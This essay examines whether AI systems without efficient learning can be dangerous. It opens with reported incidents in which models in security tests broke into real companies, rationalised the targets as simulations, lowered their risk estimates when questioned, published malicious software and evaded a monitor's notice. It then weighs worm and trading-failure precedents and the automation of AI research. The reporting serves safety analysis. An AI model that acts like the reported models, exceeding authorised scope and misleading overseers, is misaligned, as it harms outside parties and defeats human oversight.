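Anthropic calls the behavior misaligned because the model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue (biased reasoning) and was willing to keep pursuing the task even when that could harm someone (recklessness). In one exchange, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding despite that risk, it lowered the estimate to 1 or 2%.

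In 89% of its answers, Opus 4.7 acknowledged that the company was real, and in 75% it said it was authorized to access the system. When the researchers asked who had authorized it, it always conceded that its actions were not permitted. It had hardly considered authorization during the attack. The internal research model investigated at great length whether its surroundings were real and reached the wrong answer. It stopped when it recognized a company's name, but this may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed that point and let the model take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of replays.

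If each further set of ten actions had carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and 90% within 400. But if whatever kept it going at one point also kept it going at the next, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

None of the four models tried to hide what it had done, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise. Mythos 5 did deceive outsiders in the functional sense, as part of a hacking exercise, because malicious software that passes for an ordinary package works by misleading the people who install it. The evidence that it deceived its operators is much weaker. It admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when the researchers described the question as private, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools that examine a model's internal activity also found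 faint signs of doubts it did not express, but Anthropic considers those results inconclusive. Mythos 5 may have kept making its claims about a simulation because they let the work continue, rather than because anyone believed them.

Efficiency-based skeptics can partly explain what went wrong. Many of the exercises that train these models are simulations, and Anthropic suspects that this biases the models toward assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. As the skeptics predict, stored behavior failed in an unfamiliar situation. But here the failure to adapt made the system dangerous to strangers, and its hacking skills kept working, whereas the skeptics' argument treats such failures as protection.

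### Operator error, imitation and brief effects

The incidents could still be much less alarming than they sound. Someone connected the tests to the internet by mistake, and the models carried out the kind of attack their instructions described. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, treats the Claude incidents as a containment problem. A week earlier, he had said the same about an OpenAI test agent that got out of its isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* argues that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's models would have hacked anyone without prompting, and that it is unclear whether they are really escaping on their own.

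Operator error explains a lot of this behavior. Anthropic agrees that the break-ins would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, and none of the instructions specified which systems were off limits. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to quit the exercise, but the quit command was broken. It tried seven more times. When Anthropic offered the internal research model a working way to quit, the model used it in every replay that started just after its target had shut down.

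The configuration mistake gave every model the same opportunity, so it can't explain why they behaved differently. Anthropic placed nine models at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 declined to proceed every time, while Mythos 5 declined about 23% of the time.

In a separate case, Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise, which was its normal practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

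A skeptic may instead attribute the behavior to imitation. Language models are trained on many stories about hackers and rebellious computers, so a model that acts like them may only be continuing a familiar kind of text. Imitation could be part of the explanation, and nobody has ruled it out for the break-ins. But it fits the experiment on o3 poorly, because the invented documents described only what graders and company leaders wanted and never showed an AI system acting on it, and it doesn't apply to Ofria's organisms, which had no text to imitate.

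Anthropic has some evidence that reinforcement learning contributes to such behavior. It tested its models in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its eight regular models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its grading did so in 38% of runs. Anthropic also found milder forms of biased reasoning in the training of its regular models, usually where an exercise was faulty or failed to enforce its rules, but these did not become more common as training went on, and Anthropic could not identify a single cause. Even if imitation fully explained such behavior, the harm to a company whose user records a model had deleted would be the same.

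The remaining defense is that little lasting harm resulted. The Python library removed the malicious software within an hour, and the 15 systems that installed it probably all belonged to security companies that deliberately collect suspicious packages. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behavior. Clear instructions also stopped the models in the replays, so the incidents were not a loss of control.

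However, the operators didn't know that this was happening, so they did nothing to stop it. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. One ended when its time ran out and another when the model had used up its computing allowance. Anthropic found the first three incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search 141,006 old test runs. The earliest incident took place in January, and Anthropic discovered it in August. These cases show that a system can do harm before anyone begins to resist, but not how well a model would cope with operators who noticed and fought back, which is the situation that the skeptics' argument is about.

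One of Anthropic's existing monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident even if it had been watching, because the model's written reasoning made the attack look like a permitted exercise. A model's false belief that it is in a simulation can therefore mislead an overseer, whether or not the model formed it for that purpose.

Newer models did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate how often the models would ordinarily cause such harm, since an automated tester was trying to provoke them and they correctly believed the exercise was a simulation. Some of the improvement may come from training exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Anthropic had left early versions of these exercises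 out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because employees found the model more usable without them, and now thinks this was a mistake. The improvement supports the skeptics' view that such failures are engineering problems developers can fix. But Anthropic learned how serious the problem was only from attacks on real companies, because its tests before release had not revealed it.

### METR's judgment of the risk

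Causing a catastrophe takes much more than a break-in. Anthropic claimed in an August report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on safeguards and on the training meant to make the models behave well, and they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

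The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that METR's conclusions did not change. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Efficiency-based skeptics can cite the review in support of part of their conclusion, because METR also thinks that the AI systems of mid-2026 were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But METR bases this judgment on what the models could do, while the skeptics base theirs on how the models learn. The two reasons would amount to the same thing if only an efficient learner could have the capabilities that the models lacked. If broader training can supply those capabilities instead, the risk could rise well before anyone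 builds an efficient learner.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that capabilities and behavior might change suddenly as models grow. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again judged that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Reassurance based on limited capabilities must be reassessed with each new model. In October, the reviewers were not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

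## Computer worms and trading failures as precedents

Programs much simpler than Mythos 5 have done far more damage than any of the break-ins during security tests. In 2017, the NotPetya worm, which could not learn anything, cost companies around the world about $10 billion. Cases like this are evidence that software can do serious harm without being intelligent. They also give the skeptics some support, because people recovered from all of them.

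### Three worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. On November 2, 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one onto the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. It infected up to 6,000 of them within hours, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency.

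Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* explains how the Morris worm got into computers. The worm exploited a flaw in a small program that gave out information about users, and a debugging option that many administrators had left on in their mail software. It also guessed passwords, first from a list of 432 words and then from a dictionary. Morris had written all these methods into the worm in advance.

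A new copy of the worm normally checked whether the machine already had one, but one copy in seven skipped the check. Copies piled up until some machines could do nothing but run them. Morris phoned a friend, who at 3:34 a.m. posted instructions for stopping the worm, but the networks were so overloaded that the message took well over 24 hours to spread. Some sites had disconnected themselves for safety and missed the fixes that others were sending. Morris had lost control of his own program, even though it had little or no intelligence.

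Programmers at Berkeley worked out the first countermeasures by 5 a.m. and posted patches for all the flaws that evening. Staff at Purdue University found an even simpler defense, creating a directory with a particular name. The worm couldn't modify itself to get around this, although a person could easily have modified it. At the University of Pennsylvania, it made 210 attempts over 12 hours to attack machines that weren't vulnerable. Most sites had removed it after two days. It did no permanent damage, although GAO warned that a few changes could have made the damage widespread.

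SQL Slammer spread too fast for anyone to organize a defense. It appeared on January 25, 2003, and exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. SDSC, the San Diego Supercomputer Center, reported that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute and passed 75,000 within ten minutes. If a worm starts on one machine and the number doubles every d seconds, it reaches N machines after

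$$t = d \, \log_2 N$$

Reaching 75,000 machines takes about 16 doublings, or a little over two minutes at Slammer's initial speed. The Code Red worm of 2001, which doubled every 37 minutes, would have needed about ten hours. Slammer took longer than the formula predicts because its own traffic used up the capacity of the networks it spread through.

The columnist Scott Bradner (2003) recalled that three researchers had warned the year before that people would struggle to react in time to a worm like Slammer, and that some readers had been skeptical. Slammer contained no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic disabled database servers and cash machines. Network operators stopped the spread by blocking the kind of message it used. The worm existed only in a machine's working memory, so restarting the machine removed it. A patch Microsoft had released six months earlier kept it from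 coming back.

NotPetya's makers designed the worm to destroy data. Russian military hackers took over the update servers for M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program, and used them to release NotPetya on June 27, 2017, according to WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018). The worm broke into unpatched Windows computers with a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency, then collected passwords from those computers' memory and used them to enter patched computers. It brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds.

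The Danish shipping company Maersk used M.E.Doc in its Ukrainian office. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) says that NotPetya spread through the company's network in seven minutes and encrypted the infected machines in about an hour. Employees ran through the headquarters telling colleagues to unplug their computers, but the company needed two hours to disconnect its whole network. *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021) says that Maersk's IT executives had already warned that the network had too few internal barriers. The company had budgeted for a redesign but never carried it out, partly because the work didn't count toward the executives' pay.

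No patch or restart could recover the encrypted data. Maersk replaced 49,000 computers, and 17 of its 76 port terminals had trouble operating their gates or cranes. NotPetya had also wiped the roughly 150 servers that recorded how the network fitted together and who could use it. The only surviving copy of these records was in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the office offline during the attack. One employee carried it to Nigeria, and another flew with it to Britain. The company restored its main applications within two weeks, but full recovery took nearly two months.

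### The flash crash and Knight Capital

No attacker caused the trading failures. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, the main US share indexes fell 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces a summary of the US regulators' report. At 2:32 p.m., on a day when prices were already falling, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size, which took price and time into account, had lasted more than five hours.

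High-frequency traders, whose computers can buy and resell within seconds, bought some of the contracts and then began trading them back and forth. The program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. But the volume was a poor guide to how many people wanted to buy. In one period of about 15 seconds, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

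At 2:45:28, the exchange's software paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Some sellers slowed their selling, buyers returned, and the price soon began to recover. The mutual fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising.

Pauses had a different effect on individual shares. Many firms had set their systems to stop trading after a sudden fall, and when these systems stopped at about the same time, some shares had almost no buyers left. Many trades went through at a penny a share or less, or at prices as high as $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by 3 p.m., and the exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades at extreme prices.

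Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a routine update a few days earlier, when a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still contained a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A later change had disconnected the part that counted completed trades, so the function no longer stopped when an order was filled. New orders carried a signal that switched the function on.

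When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., the server began to repeat trades it had already completed. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades. Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the opening, but nobody acted on them, and the firm had no procedure for halting the system. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those servers too. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under a rule requiring brokers to control such risks.

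### Traders that learn to collude

Learning programs can also cause harm because they learn badly. The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* by simulating a market in which several traders have private information about an asset's value. Traders who compete hard reveal the information through their orders, so the price adjusts and their profits shrink. If they all hold back, they all earn more, but other investors do worse and prices are less accurate.

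Each simulated trader used a simple form of reinforcement learning, with no means of communicating and no instruction to cooperate. The traders still learned to hold back. One of the two ways they did so was a kind of threat, which they learned when random trading by other investors was limited. They traded cautiously until the price suggested that someone had stopped holding back, then traded aggressively for a while, which made it unprofitable to stop.

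Dou, Goldstein and Ji call the second route "artificial stupidity", and it can operate even when prices are too noisy for threats to work. Leaving out future profits, a trader of this kind updates its estimate of what an action earns by

$$\text{new estimate} = (1-\alpha) \times \text{old estimate} + \alpha \times \text{latest profit}$$

where α sets how fast it learns. Suppose α is 0.1, and a trader correctly estimates that a large order earns 10 on average and a small one 8. One unlucky large order loses 12, which lowers the estimate for large orders to 7.8. The trader now prefers small orders. Once it has stopped experimenting, it never places another large order, so it never discovers the mistake. An error in the other direction corrects itself, because the trader keeps choosing the action it overrates and keeps seeing the results.

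Large orders have more variable profits, so traders more often abandon them after bad luck. If the traders learn in the same way, they all become too cautious, and each profits from the others' caution. A better learner might find out that large orders are profitable and disrupt this pattern.

This simulation doesn't show that real trading firms' programs collude, but it describes a harm that people might not notice. Everyone in the market could see the flash crash, whereas this kind of collusion produces steady profits and no error messages, and investigators would find no agreement between the firms.

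### What made simple software harmful

The worms and the trading programs acted within seconds, while the people responsible for them needed minutes or days to respond. Repeating an action also took few resources, so one flaw could affect thousands of machines and one missed server could produce millions of trades. Both kinds of program had access to valuable systems. NotPetya arrived through an update its victims trusted, and Knight's software could send orders straight to the exchanges.

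The systems that the worms and trading programs reached were also tightly coupled, so trouble in one part spread to others before anyone could disconnect them. Malware spread through a Ukrainian tax program stopped cranes in distant ports, and sales of futures contracts drove down the share prices of individual companies.

Only the people who build and connect software can give it this kind of access, and the access does not depend on the software's skill-acquisition efficiency. A company that connects a language model to its payment system takes on much the same risk whether or not the model counts as intelligent.

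The cases also weaken the skeptics' premise that people can stop a fixed program by changing the conditions it faces. That works only if they act in time and their actions help. Knight's repair multiplied the faulty orders, the trading firms' pauses left shares without buyers, and some sites that disconnected from the network to escape the Morris worm cut themselves off from the fix. In each case, people responded reasonably before they understood the problem, and their response had a bad side effect.

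### Why the harm stayed limited

None of these events came close to a global catastrophe. NotPetya's $10 billion in damage equaled about 0.01% of world economic output that year, and a former White House adviser told WIRED that nobody had died. Skeptics can explain this by pointing out that fixed software gives people time to study it, and that a countermeasure that works once keeps working. Purdue's directory stopped the Morris worm everywhere it was in place, and no copy of the worm could get around it.

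This explanation is right, but the harm also stayed limited for other reasons. The Morris worm and Slammer contained no instructions to destroy data. Maersk's recovery from NotPetya depended on a server in Ghana that escaped the malware because a power cut had taken it offline. Exchanges could cancel many of the worst trades in the flash crash, but the release of a virus or an explosion at a chemical plant can't be undone. A fixed program with destructive instructions and access to something irreplaceable could therefore do much more damage than any of these did, even if engineers fully understood it within a week.

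Critics reply that newer software may also be able to vary its behavior. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each flaw a worm can exploit is present on 10% of computers, independently of the others. A worm that can exploit n flaws can then reach a share of all computers equal to

$$1 - 0.9^{\,n}$$

| Flaws the worm can exploit | Computers within reach | Within reach after defenders fix three of the flaws everywhere |
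|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 27% | 0% |
| 10 | 65% | 52% |
| 30 | 96% | 94% |

The Morris worm resembles the second row, since a few repairs were enough to stop it. In the last row, three repairs barely make a difference. The true shares would be lower, because real flaws are not independent and tend to cluster on badly maintained computers.

The worm in the last row doesn't have to learn, because its author could in principle achieve the same coverage by supplying all 30 methods in advance. Learning, or help from a system with broad expertise, becomes important when defenders fix flaws faster than the author's list can make up for. The outcome then depends on whether the attackers' software finds new methods as quickly as defenders remove old ones.

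The first malware to involve language models fell far short of this. In September 2025, a worm spread through a public library of JavaScript software by stealing programmers' login details and adding itself to their packages, infecting more than 500. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks thought a language model had probably helped write part of it, but the worm spread by a fixed method. Two months later, Google's security researchers described an experimental program that asked a language model to rewrite its code so that antivirus software would not recognize it. The program also tried to copy itself to other drives, but it was unfinished, and Google found that it could not yet break into a network.

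The second program varied its appearance rather than its methods, so it would not have moved down the table. But language models can also vary their methods. In the security test where Mythos 5 published malicious software, it spent hours trying different ways to get the email account it needed, whereas the Morris worm repeated the same attacks on machines it could not enter.

A worm that relies on a language model to adapt is likely to be slower than Slammer or easier to disrupt, at least until capable models become much smaller. Slammer could spread so quickly because it was only 376 bytes long. A language model with a trillion parameters takes up hundreds of gigabytes and needs expensive hardware, so few infected computers could run one. Malware can instead send prompts to a model that runs elsewhere, as the program Google described did, but then it stops adapting if the model's provider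 cuts off its access.

A catastrophe would probably require either software that kept finding new methods for weeks while many organizations worked to stop it, or software whose methods never changed but that did irreversible damage before anyone could start to stop it. The worms and trading failures make the second possibility easier to imagine, because in several of them most of the damage was done before anyone understood the cause. They are no evidence that software could keep finding new methods, since people needed to find each program's weakness only once.

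## Whether automating AI research needs fluid intelligence

AI researchers have to find new methods, so AI research is a hard test of what stored skill can do without fluid intelligence. Whether machines can pass it also affects how fast AI improves, because the feedback loop I. J. Good described needs machines that can do this research. Skeptics expect the work that requires invention to hold back the rest, while their critics think machines could greatly speed up AI progress without fluid intelligence.

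### The parts of a research project

| Part of the work | What stored skill can cover | What is likely to be unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Programs that resemble existing ones | Code for a design nobody has built |
| Running experiments | Starting jobs, fixing crashes, collecting results | A result that makes no sense |
| Tuning | Trying many settings and keeping the best | Very little |
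| Choosing questions | Knowing what others have tried | Judging which answer would matter |
| Inventing methods | Combining known techniques | An idea with no close precedent |

The ARC Prize organizers say that reliable automation requires enough knowledge in the training data and feedback that a machine can check. Coding, running experiments and tuning mostly meet both conditions. Choosing research questions does not, because a researcher may wait years to learn whether a question was worth asking. Inventing training methods is a mixed case, because a new method is hard to think of, but anyone with enough computing power can test whether it produces a better model.

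Suppose a project takes 100 working days: 25 for writing code, 40 for running experiments, 25 for tuning, 5 for choosing the question and 5 for inventing a method. AI systems then take over the code, experiments and tuning, and do them at 20 times human speed. Those 90 days shrink to 4.5, the other ten stay as they were, and the project takes 14.5 days. If a share p of the work goes s times as fast and the rest is unchanged, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

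$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

The time experiments take may not shrink like this, since they need computers as well as people. If the computers already run day and night, the experiments will still take 40 days no matter who starts them, and only half of the project will speed up.

| What goes 20 times as fast | Days needed | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Code and tuning (50%) | 52.5 | 1.9 |
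| Code, tuning and experiments (90%) | 14.5 | 6.9 |
| Everything except invention (95%) | 9.75 | 10.3 |
| Everything | 5 | 20 |

The difference between the 1.9-fold and 6.9-fold speedups comes entirely from computing power, so a shortage of it could hold back even a highly intelligent machine. Fluid intelligence becomes important once the routine work is fast. In the 14.5-day project, people spend ten days choosing and inventing, and a machine that could also do that work would nearly triple the speed again.

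### Invention as the bottleneck

A skeptic can object that the share of working days spent on invention understates how much progress depends on it. Invention may take only five days in a hundred, but tuning brings smaller and smaller gains as a design approaches its limits. A laboratory that automated everything except invention would reach those limits sooner and then have to wait for somebody to think of the next design.

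The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, gives this objection some support. In an April 2026 post listed in METR's *Notes*, researchers sorted the contributions by whether they came from people or AI agents. One breakthrough, Muon, a new procedure for adjusting the model's weights, came with the third record. But contestants were still finding deep ideas at the 58th record, so dozens of refinements had not removed the need for them.

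But the contest is weak evidence of what agents can invent. An agent may have read about its idea in training, and the list of records omits failed attempts. The contest's model also has only 124 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest models, so a trick that works on it may not work on them.

Skeptics could also cite Epoch AI's comparison of four measures of AI progress, three of which began to rise faster around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. A skeptic would add that a system with few attempts and no tools has to rely on its own judgment, but one index is weak evidence.

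### Many small improvements

Critics reply that small gains compound. A hundred improvements of 3% each make a system about 19 times as efficient, and 37 of them have about the same effect as one invention that triples efficiency. Each improvement may need only a familiar kind of idea and a test.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) studied where past gains came from. They trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The data improved because researchers gathered more of the web and got better at extracting and filtering text. A machine can check much of that work by training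 a model on the resulting data.

The comparison probably understates how much invention matters. It starts two years after the transformer appeared, so it leaves out the example a skeptic would mention first. It also uses small training runs, and some inventions bring large gains only in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with hypothetical figures for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each token. In his example, the design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Davidson concludes that such methods make an intelligence explosion less likely, but only slightly, based on his guess about how companies measure their progress. He asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

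Trial and error is also a worse substitute for insight when ideas must be tested at large scale. Suppose one in 1,000 of a machine's ideas works. If each test costs $100, a success costs $100,000 on average, which a large AI company could easily afford. If the ideas show their value only in a large model and each test costs $1 million, a success costs $1 billion. A researcher whose ideas work one time in ten would spend $10 million per success.

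Good judgment therefore reduces the number of experiments needed, which matters most when each one takes a lot of time or computing power. The mathematical proofs of 2026 came from a field where checking a result takes very little of either. Checking is harder in AI research, because small tests are quick but sometimes misleading, and the larger, reliable ones may occupy thousands of processors for weeks.

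### What companies report about AI's share

Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Merging code means adding it to the shared codebase, so the figure excludes discarded drafts. Merging is a stricter measure than passing automatic tests. METR's *Notes* also describe a March 2026 study of changes that AI agents had written for a standard programming benchmark. The changes had passed the tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

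Eight times as much code is not eight times as much research. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, the figure implies that coding agents alone make an individual Anthropic researcher more than twice as productive. A simple model shows why the second number is so much smaller. If code accounts for a third of the value of research and nothing else increases, output rises by

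$$8^{1/3} = 2$$

A doubling is close to the 1.9 in the example above, where half of the work was automated. It is a large gain for a company, but it doesn't show that machines have taken over the part of the work the skeptics care about. We can't tell from a count of merged code whether it reflects a new training method or a thousand routine repairs. Measurement may also be getting worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

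### The fall in pretraining loss

Another approach is to look at the results of AI research, regardless of who does it. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most other methods only harness the intelligence this stage produces.

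If a model gives probability p to each token that actually comes next, its loss over n tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

Lower loss is better, and a model that always predicted the correct next token with certainty would score 0. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so OpenAI calls it log-perplexity. The middle column below gives the figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts them into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

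| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the 13 models for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 per year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The improvement from GPT-4 to the mathematical model would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate, but takes about one at the later rate. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as developers add data and computing power, would suggest a slowdown.

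Pachocki wrote that many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come in quick succession as soon as 2027, as advances in mathematics had. This is a stronger claim than that AI can make small improvements, because the skeptics say machines can't produce fundamental advances. If AI systems did most of the inventing, the bottleneck the skeptics describe would no longer exist.

### Why the loss may have fallen faster

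The faster rate comes from less than a year of data, and it may partly reflect how OpenAI measured the loss. The test text is a small sample from OpenAI's own codebase, as the company acknowledges. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) adds that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published losses may not correct for this. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out.

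Even if the measurements are right, AI may have had little to do with the change. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together at once. The new rate might come from a backlog of ordinary human work, followed by larger training runs on computers that were already available.

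If a backlog of two years' progress arrives within six months, on top of the usual six months' progress, progress looks five times as fast although nobody has worked any faster. The slow years also lower the earlier rate, which makes the ratio even larger. OpenAI's figures fit this account, since Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at pretraining than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. gw calls this the leading explanation but not a certain one, which seems fair. A backlog would not explain a fall that continued for several more years.

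According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, OpenAI's loss breaks from its trend, but two broad indexes of capability do not. To explain this difference, METR researchers hypothesized on December 5 that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as those in a long chain of reasoning.

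Anthropic's models started to improve faster on one such index in late 2025, and some observers credit coding agents. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may instead have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models had made a similar jump in 2024, when agents were too weak to help much, and reasoning models are the usual explanation for it. In each case, the rate of improvement roughly doubled once.

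### What loss leaves out

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on limits on loss, because loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which accounts for much of models' capability. He adds that companies could game the measure and that a limit would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning.

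Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference in scores came from reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov finds that open-weight reasoning models also improved with loss held constant, about half as fast as the best open models did overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' models.

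Loss is also limited as evidence about fluid intelligence because it measures how well a model predicts after training, regardless of how much data or compute the training used. A developer can lower it with more text or a larger model, as well as with a better way of learning. A falling loss is therefore good evidence that pretraining still works, but not that models learn more from each example.

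### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports a delay of at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that pretraining will not begin before January. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

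Amodei also announced that, to slow the feedback loop, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, and may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that legislation include similar speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over building their successors. He still considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

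A 14-day wait adds relatively little time while people set the pace of research. If a generation of models takes 90 days, the wait adds about 16%. But if automation made the cycle 6.9 times as fast, a generation would take 13 days, and the wait would roughly double that to 27. A fixed wait also sets a minimum time for each pass through the loop. In Ord's analysis, this is the condition that keeps growth finite, though finite growth can still be very fast.

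The announcement shows that people with inside knowledge of the models take self-improvement seriously enough to accept a delay. It is weaker evidence that models will soon be able to do the research needed to improve themselves. A company might reasonably delay even if it thought the chance of this was 5%, and Amodei has not tied the delay to any measurement of how much research the models do.

### Automated research without superintelligence

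Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a middle position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They regard AI as transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that the result would be superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended tasks. Automated research might widen it by producing systems that are ever better at coding and proving theorems but still can't decide what is worth doing.

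They also argue that people and organizations, more than the technology, will determine how soon AI changes society. A hospital can buy access to a better model in an afternoon, but may need years to change its procedures, retrain its staff and work out who is responsible for mistakes. If AI research sped up sevenfold, everything else would therefore speed up by much less. They want governments to use this delay to reform institutions, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defense against the risks of AI.

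This is a strong argument about AI's benefits and its effects on work. It applies less to attacks, because a criminal who uses AI against a hospital doesn't need the hospital to adopt anything. AI companies also adopt their own tools unusually fast, as Anthropic's code figure suggests, so institutions will slow the feedback loop least where it would start. That makes resilience more urgent, and Kapoor and his co-authors would probably agree.

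### How stored skill could produce an efficient learner

The view that broad training is enough and the view that efficient learners are the real danger could describe two stages of the same process. AI systems with a great deal of stored research skill, but little ability to learn from a few examples, might discover how to build a system that learns as efficiently as a person. That system would be dangerous for the reasons Byrnes gives, though he thinks it is unlikely to be developed this way.

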